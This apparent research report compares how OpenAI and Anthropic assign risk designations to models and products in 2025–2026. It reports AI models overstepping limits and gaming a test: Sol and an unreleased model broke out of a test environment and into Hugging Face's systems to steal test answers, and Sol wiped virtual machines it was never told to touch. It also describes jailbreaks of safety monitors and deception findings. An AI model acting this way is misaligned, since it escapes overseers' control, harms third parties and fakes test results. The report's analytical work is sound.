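Outside testers also got past the monitor. In 1,375 hours of work, one group found 14 partial universal jailbreaks and six complete ones, meaning methods that worked on all six sample requests OpenAI had provided. Another group confirmed 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a single-message jailbreak that worked on 78 percent of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 tries.

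OpenAI still judged the risk sufficiently minimized. It relied mainly on the difficulty of finding jailbreaks, on catching people who used them, and on fixing those that became public. The institute's success in finding a jailbreak in ten hours weakens the first argument. Catching people seems more promising in cybersecurity than in biology, since the campaigns OpenAI worries about require long and repeated use, but the false alarms make detection harder.

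OpenAI's description of how it protected the weights was no more specific than in July 2025. It still refers to protecting the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", probably because OpenAI copied the paragraph from the older card.

### A smaller Codex outside the designation

A week later, OpenAI released a faster model for Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes it as a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex that makes quick edits while a programmer watches. OpenAI first offered it to ChatGPT Pro subscribers and a few API partners. GPT-5.3-Codex was designated High in cybersecurity and biology, but Spark was not High in either, so someone using Codex could now switch between models with different designations.

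OpenAI gave Codex-Spark the same safety training, tested it for dangerous capabilities, and stated that it had no plausible chance of reaching High in cybersecurity or biology. OpenAI had published no such statement about biology for its fast chat models. The announcement includes no scores for either area, so outsiders can't check the conclusion, but they know that OpenAI considered the question.

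The gap between the two models may also matter less as OpenAI combines them. The company expected Codex to eventually answer quickly while passing longer jobs to other models in the background. A user who chose the fast model could then still have work passed to the model designated High.

### The Midas Project's complaint

OpenAI had promised safeguards for its own use of a model at this level, as well as for customers' use. Its framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, when the company uses such a model internally on a large scale. A model this capable at hacking could, for example, copy its own weights to an outside computer or sabotage the company's research.

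The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. The group argued that OpenAI had broken its own framework, which California law now required it to follow (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

The dispute was about when the requirement applies. The Midas Project thought a High cybersecurity designation was enough to trigger it. OpenAI replied that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. In the model's system card, OpenAI had called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

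OpenAI acknowledged that its framework could seem to require safeguards for any internal deployment of a High model, regardless of autonomy, which is how the Midas Project had read it. OpenAI published its own interpretation on the day of the release, in the card for the model whose compliance depended on it. The Midas Project's objection that any clarification should have come earlier seems fair, even if OpenAI is right about what it originally meant.

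OpenAI's narrower reading still left it with a factual claim to defend, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson cited indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. But OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this ability, and several of its own observations pointed the other way:

- OpenAI thought the simulated networks suggested improved "long-horizon autonomy".
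- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on hard security tasks after tens of hours.
- Two days after the complaint became public, OpenAI advertised its latest frontier models as able to work autonomously for "hours, days or weeks".

The advertisement may describe a less demanding ability than the framework does, since a model can keep coding for days without being able to pursue a hidden goal. The bigger weakness is that OpenAI applied two standards of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but as lacking autonomy because tests had not demonstrated any. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, the safeguards would probably have been required even under its own reading of the framework.

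As a partial safeguard, OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, and it took the results as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex was unlikely to misbehave. But the monitoring reviewed activity after it had happened, and OpenAI acknowledged that it would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert misbehavior but much greater skill at sabotage. It warned that developers could rely less on the argument that a model is unable to do such things.

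California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan (2026) returned to the dispute in July in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, but mentioned no ruling or penalty.

The complaint exposed a limit of designations tied to products. Customers reach a model through monitors, account checks and access rules, but employees may use it without them. The risk from internal use therefore depends on the model's weights and OpenAI's internal controls, regardless of which products it sells to the public.

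### GPT-5.4 Thinking and a general-purpose designation

The restriction to coding lasted one month, until OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking for general use in ChatGPT and the API on March 5, 2026, and treated it as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI explained in the system card that the model's results closely matched those of GPT-5.3-Codex and again passed all three early-warning thresholds.

The new model passed 11 of the 15 simulated networks, one fewer than GPT-5.3-Codex. It scored 86 percent on CVE-Bench, below the 87 percent OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had rated below High. CVE-Bench alone is therefore unlikely to have kept GPT-5.2-Codex below the threshold. A better explanation is that GPT-5.2-Codex had passed only eight of the simulated networks.

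The general-purpose model solved five of Irregular's 11 long scenarios, while the coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had solved none. Planning a long attack seems to have depended at least as much on general reasoning as on training for software work. By March, then, OpenAI had little reason to treat hacking ability as specific to Codex.

OpenAI also changed the safeguards. It stopped moving suspicious users to weaker models and began blocking individual high-risk messages from some business customers instead. These customers had zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI does not keep their data, and had not joined Trusted Access. For customers whose data it did keep, OpenAI relied on monitoring and later action against malicious accounts, presumably because it could still investigate their activity afterward.

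As a result, two people could send the same request to the same model, under the same High designation, and only one would be blocked. The designation required OpenAI to have adequate safeguards, and the customer's terms determined which ones applied. Using product differences this way is more defensible than using them to leave a product undesignated, because OpenAI still had to show that each arrangement was adequate.

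### GPT-5.4 mini and a second look at GPT-5

OpenAI rated the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, released on March 17, below High in cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement. It published only two cybersecurity scores for the model, both fairly close to the larger model's: 81 percent against 88 on the hacking puzzles, and 83 percent against 86 on CVE-Bench. It did not publish a result for the simulated networks, the test that had best separated High models from earlier ones.

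OpenAI explained the biology decision in much more detail, and in doing so reversed its precautionary rating of GPT-5. It cited a randomized trial in which novices attempted virology tasks in a real laboratory. One group had only ordinary internet access, while the other could also use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without safety classifiers. GPT-5 was added partway through the trial.

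The main measure was whether participants could complete a sequence of steps modeled on reverse genetics, a way of producing viruses from cloned genetic material. 5.2 percent of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group. OpenAI called this "compelling evidence" that GPT-5 had not reached High. It then compared GPT-5.4 mini with GPT-5.

| Biology test | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 mini, counting refusals as successes |
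|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 41.9% | 46.5% | 47.0% |
| Errors in published protocols | 36.7% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 74.3% | 71.7% | 77.8% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 32.8% | 31.9% | 33.1% |

GPT-5.4 mini did worse than GPT-5 on three of the four tests if refusals count as failures, and better on three if they count as successes. OpenAI reasonably concluded that the two were about equally capable. GPT-5.4 mini's rating therefore depends on GPT-5's, which depends largely on the trial.

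The trial is far better evidence than multiple-choice questions because it measured what novices managed to do. But it doesn't rule out a substantial effect. So few people finished the main sequence that comparing the two rates reveals little about small or moderate differences. An estimate across tasks suggested that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. A possible two-and-a-half-fold improvement would arguably have left room for doubt under the precautionary standard OpenAI used in 2025.

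OpenAI kept the High designation for its later, stronger models. It also gave GPT-5.4 mini its full safety training, including for biology. Removing a precaution when better evidence becomes available helps make precautionary designations workable. Google had done something similar with Deep Think.

### All three GPT-5.6 models

OpenAI took a broader approach with GPT-5.6, treating all three models in the family as High in biology and cybersecurity. Sol is the most capable, Terra costs less, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI released them on July 9, 2026, after first offering them to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request.

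OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) presents this as the first High designation for smaller and faster members of a model family. GPT-5.5 Instant had received a High designation two months earlier, so OpenAI apparently regarded it as a separate model rather than a small member of the GPT-5.5 family.

OpenAI tested the new models' cybersecurity skills on 63 hacking puzzles that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved. Sol scored 96.7 percent, Terra did better than GPT-5.5, and Luna fell between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. All three exceeded the High threshold. Luna's result especially supports designating the whole family, because OpenAI's cheapest new model outscored GPT-5.4, which the company had treated as High in March.

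OpenAI could rely on Sol alone to rule out the higher Critical level, reasoning that if Sol had not reached it, the weaker Terra and Luna had not either. To assign High, OpenAI needed results from each model, because a strong model's success doesn't show that a weaker one would succeed. The outside evaluations OpenAI reports, from SecureBio, Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute, all concern Sol.

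The biology designation was again precautionary. OpenAI used four tests for High capability, and scores exceeded its reference levels on three, but it thought two of those three might have become too easy to be informative. It added that further laboratory studies could change the conclusion. OpenAI also used three tests of the design skills relevant to Critical capability, and no score reached the reference level.

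### Same designation, different safeguards

OpenAI gave the three models different safeguards, adapted to each model's abilities, and required each set to sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Sol and Terra, for example, run with new "activation classifiers", which monitor a model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still producing it. OpenAI doesn't list Luna among the models that have them.

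Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interfere with legitimate work, so it let ChatGPT and Codex users retry a blocked request on a less capable model. It had done something similar with GPT-5.3-Codex, but had moved suspicious users automatically rather than letting them choose.

Tailoring safeguards to each model lets a developer designate a whole family without burdening the small models with restrictions only the largest one needs. It also gives developers less reason to leave a borderline model undesignated. The drawback is that customers and regulators can no longer infer much about the protections from a "High" designation. When OpenAI designated only one or two models, the designation came with a fairly definite set of safeguards. With GPT-5.6, outsiders have to judge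 each set separately.

### Whether Sol had reached Critical

Within weeks, an incident raised doubts about the rating. OpenAI disclosed in July that Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken out of an internal test environment through a previously unknown flaw. The models then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking.

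Before releasing Sol, OpenAI had concluded that Sol could find flaws and develop parts of attacks but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target. OpenAI had run Sol for days against browsers and other well-defended software, and it had not produced a complete working attack. The UK AI Security Institute had found that in seven of ten attempts, Sol completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that had no active defenders. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten.

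A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, both thought the incident appeared to meet the definition. Johnston added that it might not, because the flaws the models used may not have included the most severe kind, such as those giving control of a computer's operating system.

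The incident is strong evidence that OpenAI's tests had underestimated what its models could do together, but weaker evidence about Sol, because a more capable model took part and the public account doesn't separate their contributions. When Nolan asked whether the models had met the Critical standard, OpenAI did not answer directly and promised a technical report. On August 6, it again rated Sol below Critical, and it made its announcement about Astra the next day.

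The incident also revived the complaint from February. Johnston argued that models that had worked independently for days clearly had long-range autonomy, so the safeguards OpenAI had considered unnecessary should now apply. This argument is stronger than the original because it accepts OpenAI's interpretation of the framework. OpenAI had already found that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to exceed its instructions when used inside the company. In one case, Sol couldn't find three virtual machines that a user wanted to delete, so it chose three others and started destroying their contents.

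### Two models named Sol

On August 6, OpenAI put new versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT, replacing GPT-5.5 Instant. Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions, so Sol in ChatGPT and Sol in Codex were different models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, distinguishes the versions by month and states that the new models do not replace the July ones.

This is the reverse of the usual complaint about product designations, because OpenAI gave the same rating to two different models that appeared to be one. It assessed the August models separately rather than assuming that the designation applied to them because of their name.

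OpenAI reassessed the August models but skipped some tests. Both models exceeded the reference levels on three of the four biology tests for High capability. OpenAI ran two of the three biology tests for Critical capability and skipped the last because its result could no longer change the outcome under OpenAI's majority rule. It did not repeat the tests of AI self-improvement because the new Sol's general abilities were similar to the old one's. It ran the cybersecurity tests on nearly finished versions of the models and did no further training meant to improve their hacking ability before release.

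Luna exceeded the High threshold on hacking puzzles but missed it on CVE-Bench, and it passed eight of 13 simulated networks. GPT-5.4 Thinking had passed nine of those 13, and the new Sol passed ten of the 12 for which OpenAI reports a result. In February, OpenAI had said a model needed strong results on all three kinds of test to qualify as High, so the August Luna would not have qualified under that rule.

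OpenAI doesn't explain the change. It may have given more weight to the harder hacking puzzles, or decided that separating Luna from the rest of the family wasn't worth the risk. Either way, OpenAI was more cautious than when it left GPT-5.2-Codex undesignated because the model fell short in one area.

OpenAI rated the August models below Critical mainly because they were similar to the July models. This is sensible if the July rating was right, but that rating was in dispute after the Hugging Face incident, and any mistake in it would carry over to the August models.

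### Maximum effort for danger, minimum effort for daily use

The August update also gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider for Sol's reasoning effort. OpenAI tested dangerous capabilities at the highest effort. It tested everyday safety, such as how the models respond to a user in a mental health crisis, at the lowest effort available in the product.

A capability test is meant to find the most a model could do for someone determined to misuse it, and that person can choose the highest reasoning setting. OpenAI had found that all three GPT-5.6 models became substantially better at developing attacks as they reasoned longer, so a rating based on quick answers would have underestimated them. For everyday safety tests, OpenAI wanted to know what most people would encounter, and most conversations use little reasoning.

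This approach avoids much of the confusion that settings caused in earlier cases. OpenAI had already tested GPT-5.5 Instant this way, and in the August card it makes the practice a general rule for the release.

But a model can also become less safe at higher effort settings. OpenAI suspected that the July version of Sol overstepped its instructions partly because it was more persistent at the highest settings, which OpenAI's staff used widely. Tests at the lowest effort could miss that behavior, and capability tests at the highest effort aren't designed to look for it. The danger is greatest in long coding tasks, where a model may have access to files and passwords for hours. Testing a model on quick replies about someone's health does little to predict its behavior in those tasks.

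## Anthropic's safety levels, assigned to models

Anthropic designated models from the start, while OpenAI took about a year to go from designating a single agent to designating a whole family of models. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic gave each new Claude model an AI Safety Level, or ASL, which set how strongly the company had to guard the model against misuse and theft. Until May 2025, every Claude model was at ASL-2, the baseline, which required Anthropic to train the model to refuse dangerous requests and to protect its weights from opportunistic thieves.

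That month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 at ASL-3 and Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. The *System Card* (2025) for the release describes two models, each with its own series of snapshots saved during training. They had different weights, so the two ratings applied to separate models rather than to one model in two products.

A model reaches CBRN-3, the threshold at issue, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic measured this help against the tools available in 2023, while OpenAI's baseline was 2021.

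### What separated Opus 4 from Sonnet 4

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 that its next most advanced model would get the stronger protections whether or not tests showed a need. The tests therefore mattered most for Sonnet 4, which Anthropic wanted to leave at the lower level.

In the main experiment, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only ordinary internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model without safeguards, with extended thinking and research tools. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte gave the internet group an average score of 25 percent, the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent. Anthropic calculates a model's "uplift" by dividing its group's average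 by the internet group's.

| Test | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Anthropic's reference points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in weapons planning | 1.53× | 1.70× | 2.53× | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant added risk from 5× |
| Virology task 1 | Lower than Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 | Below 0.5 rules out ASL-3, above 0.8 points to it |
| Virology task 2 | Lower than Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | 0.720 | Same |
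| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 18 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |

Opus 4's uplift was below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, but the company thought it was too close to rule out ASL-3. That caution was reasonable, because the internet group's average had a margin of 13 points either way. If the group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, Opus 4 would have exceeded 2.8. Sonnet 4 would have exceeded it only if the group had averaged below 15 percent, which is still within the margin. The Sonnet 4 snapshot that Anthropic tested was also earlier and probably less capable than the released model.

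The virology tasks tested whether a model could work through a complex process for acquiring a pathogen, including the design work and the laboratory protocols. Opus 4 scored above the upper mark on one of the two tasks. Sonnet 4 scored between the lower and upper marks on both, and Anthropic's own rule called for more evaluation in that range. A developer trying to rule out a danger needs the model to score below the lower mark, though Anthropic points out that Sonnet 4 stayed below the upper one.

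Sonnet 4's lower level therefore depended heavily on expert judgment. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned both models over three days and found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. They thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process. Both models still made errors that would have stopped many real attackers. There is good evidence that Opus 4 was the more dangerous model, but weaker evidence that the line between ASL-2 and ASL-3 belonged between them.

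Anthropic's policy required the stronger protections for Opus 4 because Anthropic had not determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic, however, presented the model's level as a precaution that the policy allowed. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the model as having triggered ASL-3, which seems fair even though nobody had shown that Opus 4 had reached the threshold.

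### What ASL-3 required

To deploy Opus 4, Anthropic had to make it "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its weapons-related capabilities. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets this as a duty to identify the most likely ways the model could help someone make such a weapon and significantly obstruct them. It rejects a stricter reading that would require perfect protection, because the drawbacks would be out of proportion to the benefits.

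Anthropic expected an attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field. Its main defense was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check what users send and what Claude writes, and block dangerous content as it appears. At first, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

In a public challenge against an earlier version of the classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight forbidden questions, but only four got answers to all eight. Those four needed about 50 hours on average. Anthropic warned that the classifiers it deployed might be less robust, because they were smaller and it had tuned them to raise fewer false alarms.

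Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This limited availability would hinder someone who needed steady help for months, but it would be less of an obstacle to someone who saved up questions for a day when a jailbreak worked. Anthropic acknowledged that short bursts of help might be more useful than it assumed.

The ASL-3 security standard required strong protection of model weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. It did not cover governments that specifically targeted Anthropic, or insiders with standing access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic added more than 100 controls. An employee who wanted access to the weights needed a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval. The company also began limiting how fast data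 could leave its systems, which gives it more time to notice a theft because model weights are very large files.

### Whether the level followed the model everywhere

Anthropic's documents contain no separate ratings of Opus 4 for different products. They suggest that a single level applied to the model wherever Anthropic offered it, though the evidence is more direct for some forms of access than for others.

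| Form of access | Evidence in Anthropic's documents |
|---|---|
| Extended thinking on or off | Tests in both modes, and one level for the model |
| Claude app and API | Continuing checks that safeguards work consistently across products |
| Cloud resellers | An explicit requirement to meet the standard in partners' systems |
| Claude Code | No exception for it in the activation report, which doesn't mention it |

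The extended thinking setting lets the model reason for longer before it answers. Anthropic tested each snapshot with the setting on and off where possible, then gave its decision-makers a report with all the snapshots' scores. It also tested Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards in both modes. On clearly harmful requests of all kinds, the model responded harmlessly 98.4 percent of the time in standard mode and 99.1 percent with extended thinking. The safeguards blocked every harmful response to the biology prompts.

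Indirect evidence also suggests that the classifiers apply to the API. Anthropic paid outside firms to watch for stolen API keys, especially those of customers exempt from the classifiers. Those customers' keys would be no more useful to an attacker than any others if the classifiers didn't apply to the API.

The standard is most explicit about resellers. Anthropic had to document how its models would meet every criterion even in a partner's system with different safeguards. The activation report lists consistent classifiers and uniform access controls across these systems, but the technical details of monitoring and rapid response could differ. Partners that hosted the weights had to match Anthropic's security controls. Anthropic keeps confidential its account of how the deployment safeguards work in partners' systems, so outsiders cannot check it.

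Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, should have had the same protections whenever it ran Opus 4. That is an inference from the general rule, since the activation report doesn't discuss it.

Before Anthropic put an existing model into a new kind of product, or offered a significantly new form of access such as fine-tuning, its Responsible Scaling Officer had to consider whether the safeguards would still work. This review could change the safeguards without reassessing the model's capabilities. By contrast, the launch of ChatGPT agent prompted OpenAI to assign a risk designation.

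A safety level also covered only the model it was assigned to, so someone who switched from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4 moved from an ASL-3 model to an ASL-2 one. Anthropic's approach prevented gaps in safeguards between products that ran the same model, but not between different models. Whether the lower safeguards on Sonnet 4 were safe depended on how good the evidence about that model was.

### Exemptions for vetted users

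Anthropic let some customers use Opus 4 without certain classifiers. A biodefense laboratory, for example, may need detailed answers about pathogens that Anthropic would block for everyone else. Anthropic manually checked each applicant's legitimacy, security practices and record of following its rules. It kept monitoring exempt customers and could turn the classifiers back on if it suspected misuse.

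These exemptions changed the safeguards but not the model's ASL-3 designation. The ASL-3 standard allowed Anthropic to give trusted users a version with reduced safeguards, provided that other controls offered "equivalent levels of assurance". For those customers, vetting and monitoring replaced the classifiers. Anthropic recognized that an attacker might gain approval under false pretenses or steal an approved customer's key, but considered this unlikely.

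### What remained of the levels in 2026

By June 2026, Anthropic was working under version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company now publishes periodic Risk Reports that cover all its models and safeguards together. It must also publish a risk analysis of any new model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analyzed publicly.

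The capability thresholds still describe what a model can do. CB-1 closely resembles the chemical and biological part of the old CBRN-3 threshold, and covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training. CB-2 covers new weapons. A model reaches it if it can replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

Anthropic now uses the term "ASL-3" mainly as a name for protections, such as the weapons classifiers and the security controls. Its summary of findings states which thresholds the new model has reached and how much risk remains after safeguards, but gives no overall safety level. Anthropic may also spend less effort deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold if the necessary safeguards are already in place. This makes sense when the answer wouldn't change what the company does, but it leaves outsiders with less information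 about the model itself.

Anthropic continued to assess later models individually. It concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold for automating AI research, and compared that model's abilities with those of Mythos 5.

### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are one model, with "the same underlying model weights" according to the system card. Fable was for the general public, while Mythos went first to members of Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that defend important software.

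| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Shared with Mythos 5 | Shared with Fable 5 |
| Weapons finding | CB-1 but not CB-2 | CB-1 but not CB-2 |
| Access | General public | Vetted partners |
| Cybersecurity requests | Passed to Claude Opus 4.8 | Answered for Glasswing partners |
| Biology and chemistry requests | Mostly passed to Claude Opus 4.8 | Answered for approved researchers, under a planned program |

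Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capability, though it said it was hard to be fully confident. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In one exercise, six biologists, each working with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist did better than all three teams that had one. Six teams are too few to prove that the model can replace a specialist, but the result explains why Anthropic was worried.

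The capability finding applies to both Fable and Mythos because it describes what their shared weights can do without safeguards. Anthropic tested this on Mythos 5 and on a version trained not to refuse. The company then had to explain, for each product, why dangerous people wouldn't get access to those capabilities. For Fable, it argues that classifiers intercept dangerous requests. For Mythos, it relies on having vetted the users. Either argument could fail without changing the capability finding, but a new finding about the weights would affect both products.

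Anthropic reports that an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak for Fable in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test. When a classifier intercepts a request in the Claude app, Opus 4.8 answers it and the app tells the user. The API blocks the request by default and returns a reason. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Like OpenAI's rerouting of Codex users, this safeguard works only if the weaker model really cannot complete those requests.

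Safeguards can also change quickly while the weights stay the same. Two days after the launch, Anthropic revised Fable's safeguards so that requests about building advanced AI models also went to an Opus model. Later in June, the company suspended access to Fable and Mythos. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a jailbreak had prompted US export controls, and that a new classifier in Fable blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Both products returned by July 1.

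Fable and Mythos share the same weights, and classifiers offer no protection if someone steals them. Anthropic thought that a determined and well-resourced government could have a significant chance of obtaining the model's unrestricted biological capabilities, for example by theft. It kept its ASL-3 security, which was never designed to stop such an attacker.

The product names do not always show which safeguards apply. Anthropic's launch announcement describes the planned program for biologists as Fable 5 without its biology safeguards in one place and as access to Mythos 5 in another. Both descriptions fit because the weights are the same, but "Mythos" can mean a version with either the cybersecurity or the biology safeguards lifted.

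By September, Anthropic was limiting direct use of Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organizations, but was also using its capabilities in Claude Security, a product open to all Claude Enterprise customers. Whether that arrangement is safe depends on what Claude Security lets customers do, which can't be determined by assessing the model's weights. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again described Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, and said Mythos was available through verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

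### One answer for every product, and what it costs

Anthropic assigns each model a single safety level based on its dangerous capabilities. A customer can't avoid that designation by moving from the app to the API or by turning off extended thinking. If the company launches another product on a model it has already assessed, it can focus on whether the safeguards will work in that product.

Classifiers use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions from people who pose little risk. With Opus 4, Anthropic limited these drawbacks by blocking only a narrow range of content. With Fable, it sent most biology and chemistry requests, including those from students and medical researchers, to a weaker model. Anthropic said that it wanted to release Fable safely as soon as possible, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", and that it hoped to narrow them.

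In the company's early data, fewer than 5 percent of Fable sessions involved a switch to Opus 4.8. The restrictions affect some users more than others, since a biologist might run into the classifiers all day while an accountant might never notice them. Because the restrictions depend on the subject of a request, they have little effect on a product that has nothing to do with biology or hacking.

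Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable, Mythos and models of similar ability for 30 days, including traffic through resellers, to help it detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. The rule applies regardless of how a customer uses the model, so it also covers a company that uses Fable only to sort invoices.

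## Whether frameworks and laws apply to models, systems or deployments

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers deployments as well as models. A new deployment triggers an assessment, the capability thresholds describe what a model can do, and the safeguards depend on how OpenAI plans to offer the model. If the framework covered only models, OpenAI would have departed from its own rules by designating a single product. Anthropic's practice of giving each model one safety level fits the common view that developers wrote if-then commitments about models.

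### Three words in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI has to apply the framework to a "new or updated deployment" if the release could plausibly reach a capability threshold and no earlier safeguards report deals with the risks. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model it plans to release outside the company, such as o1 or o3
- any agentic system that substantially advances what AI can do, including significant agents that only its own staff use
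- any change in how it offers an existing model that makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding significant features
- incremental updates and distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in capability

A product can therefore come under the framework without a new model. If OpenAI gave an old model a browser and a terminal, that could be a significant enough change to require new reports.

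Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI refers to "the model" or "covered systems" instead. The choice of word would matter for Heron, the invented model from the start of this report, which could coach a beginner through a dangerous procedure only with long reasoning and a browser.

| Question | OpenAI's wording | Consequence for Heron, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| What starts an assessment? | "new or updated deployment" | Launching the agent starts one, but the unchanged chat assistant doesn't |
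| What counts as High in biology? | "The model can provide" the help | The weights are High, whichever product uses them |
| What does OpenAI test? | "every covered model" | One set of results describes the weights |
| What needs safeguards against misuse? | "Covered systems" | The agent may need them when quick chat does not |
| What needs stronger security? | "High capability models" | OpenAI must protect the one set of weights |

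The testing rules mostly support rating the model. OpenAI promises to test with its strongest settings and supporting software, so it would test Heron with long reasoning and a browser even if it planned to sell only quick chat. It would then rate Heron as High.

The same passage also contains the best argument for rating a product, though that argument fails for any model that OpenAI also sells through its API. OpenAI writes that testers should tailor their methods to the access it expects attackers to have. For example, they should try fine-tuning if OpenAI is going to release the weights. By analogy, someone could argue that testers can leave out the browser if users of quick chat can't attach one. But if the model is also available through the API, an attacker can connect a browser there.

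OpenAI's definitions of Critical capability explicitly include tools. A model is Critical in biology if it "can be connected to tools and equipment" that let it create a threat without human help, and one of the cybersecurity definitions refers to a "tool-augmented model". The definitions cover what a model could do with tools, even if a particular product doesn't include them. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in September 2026, it described what Astra could do "with the right tools and access" and called it the first model at that level.

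Any single word is limited evidence of what the framework applies to, because the framework also refers to a "deployment" reaching a threshold and a "system" crossing one. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists Operator and deep research, which are products, as examples of a "frontier model release". OpenAI seems to have used the terms loosely because a release usually included a new model, a new product and a new deployment at once.

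The rules for choosing safeguards are clearer. OpenAI first identifies how severe harm could happen "in the proposed deployment" and then chooses safeguards for each possibility. Two products that share a model rated High can therefore have different safeguards, as long as both sets are good enough. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards because it can reuse existing ones. Under the framework, OpenAI can already treat Heron's agent and chat assistant differently without giving the same weights two ratings.

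### Who settles doubtful cases

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses, appoints the group's members and chair. Leadership can accept any remaining risk and decide without the group's participation. A committee of OpenAI's board can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

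*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins et al., 2025) classifies what the framework demands, requests, encourages, discourages, allows or refuses, and compares its coverage with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. It finds that the framework requests evaluation of only a small minority of those risks, encourages OpenAI to deploy systems with "Medium" capability for severe harm, and allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones.

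The text of OpenAI's framework clearly supports the finding about the chief executive. It says High systems "must have" sufficient safeguards before deployment, but leadership makes the final decision on whether the safeguards are sufficient. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

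The finding about "Medium" capability is less persuasive. OpenAI removed that label from the 2025 version, and any policy with a threshold has to allow releases below it. Coggins and colleagues analyzed what the text permits, which can differ from what the company does. For example, OpenAI added safeguards to ChatGPT agent without proof that it had reached High. Still, if OpenAI designates one version of a system but not a closely related one, nobody outside the company can use the framework to overrule that choice.

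### Models made from other models

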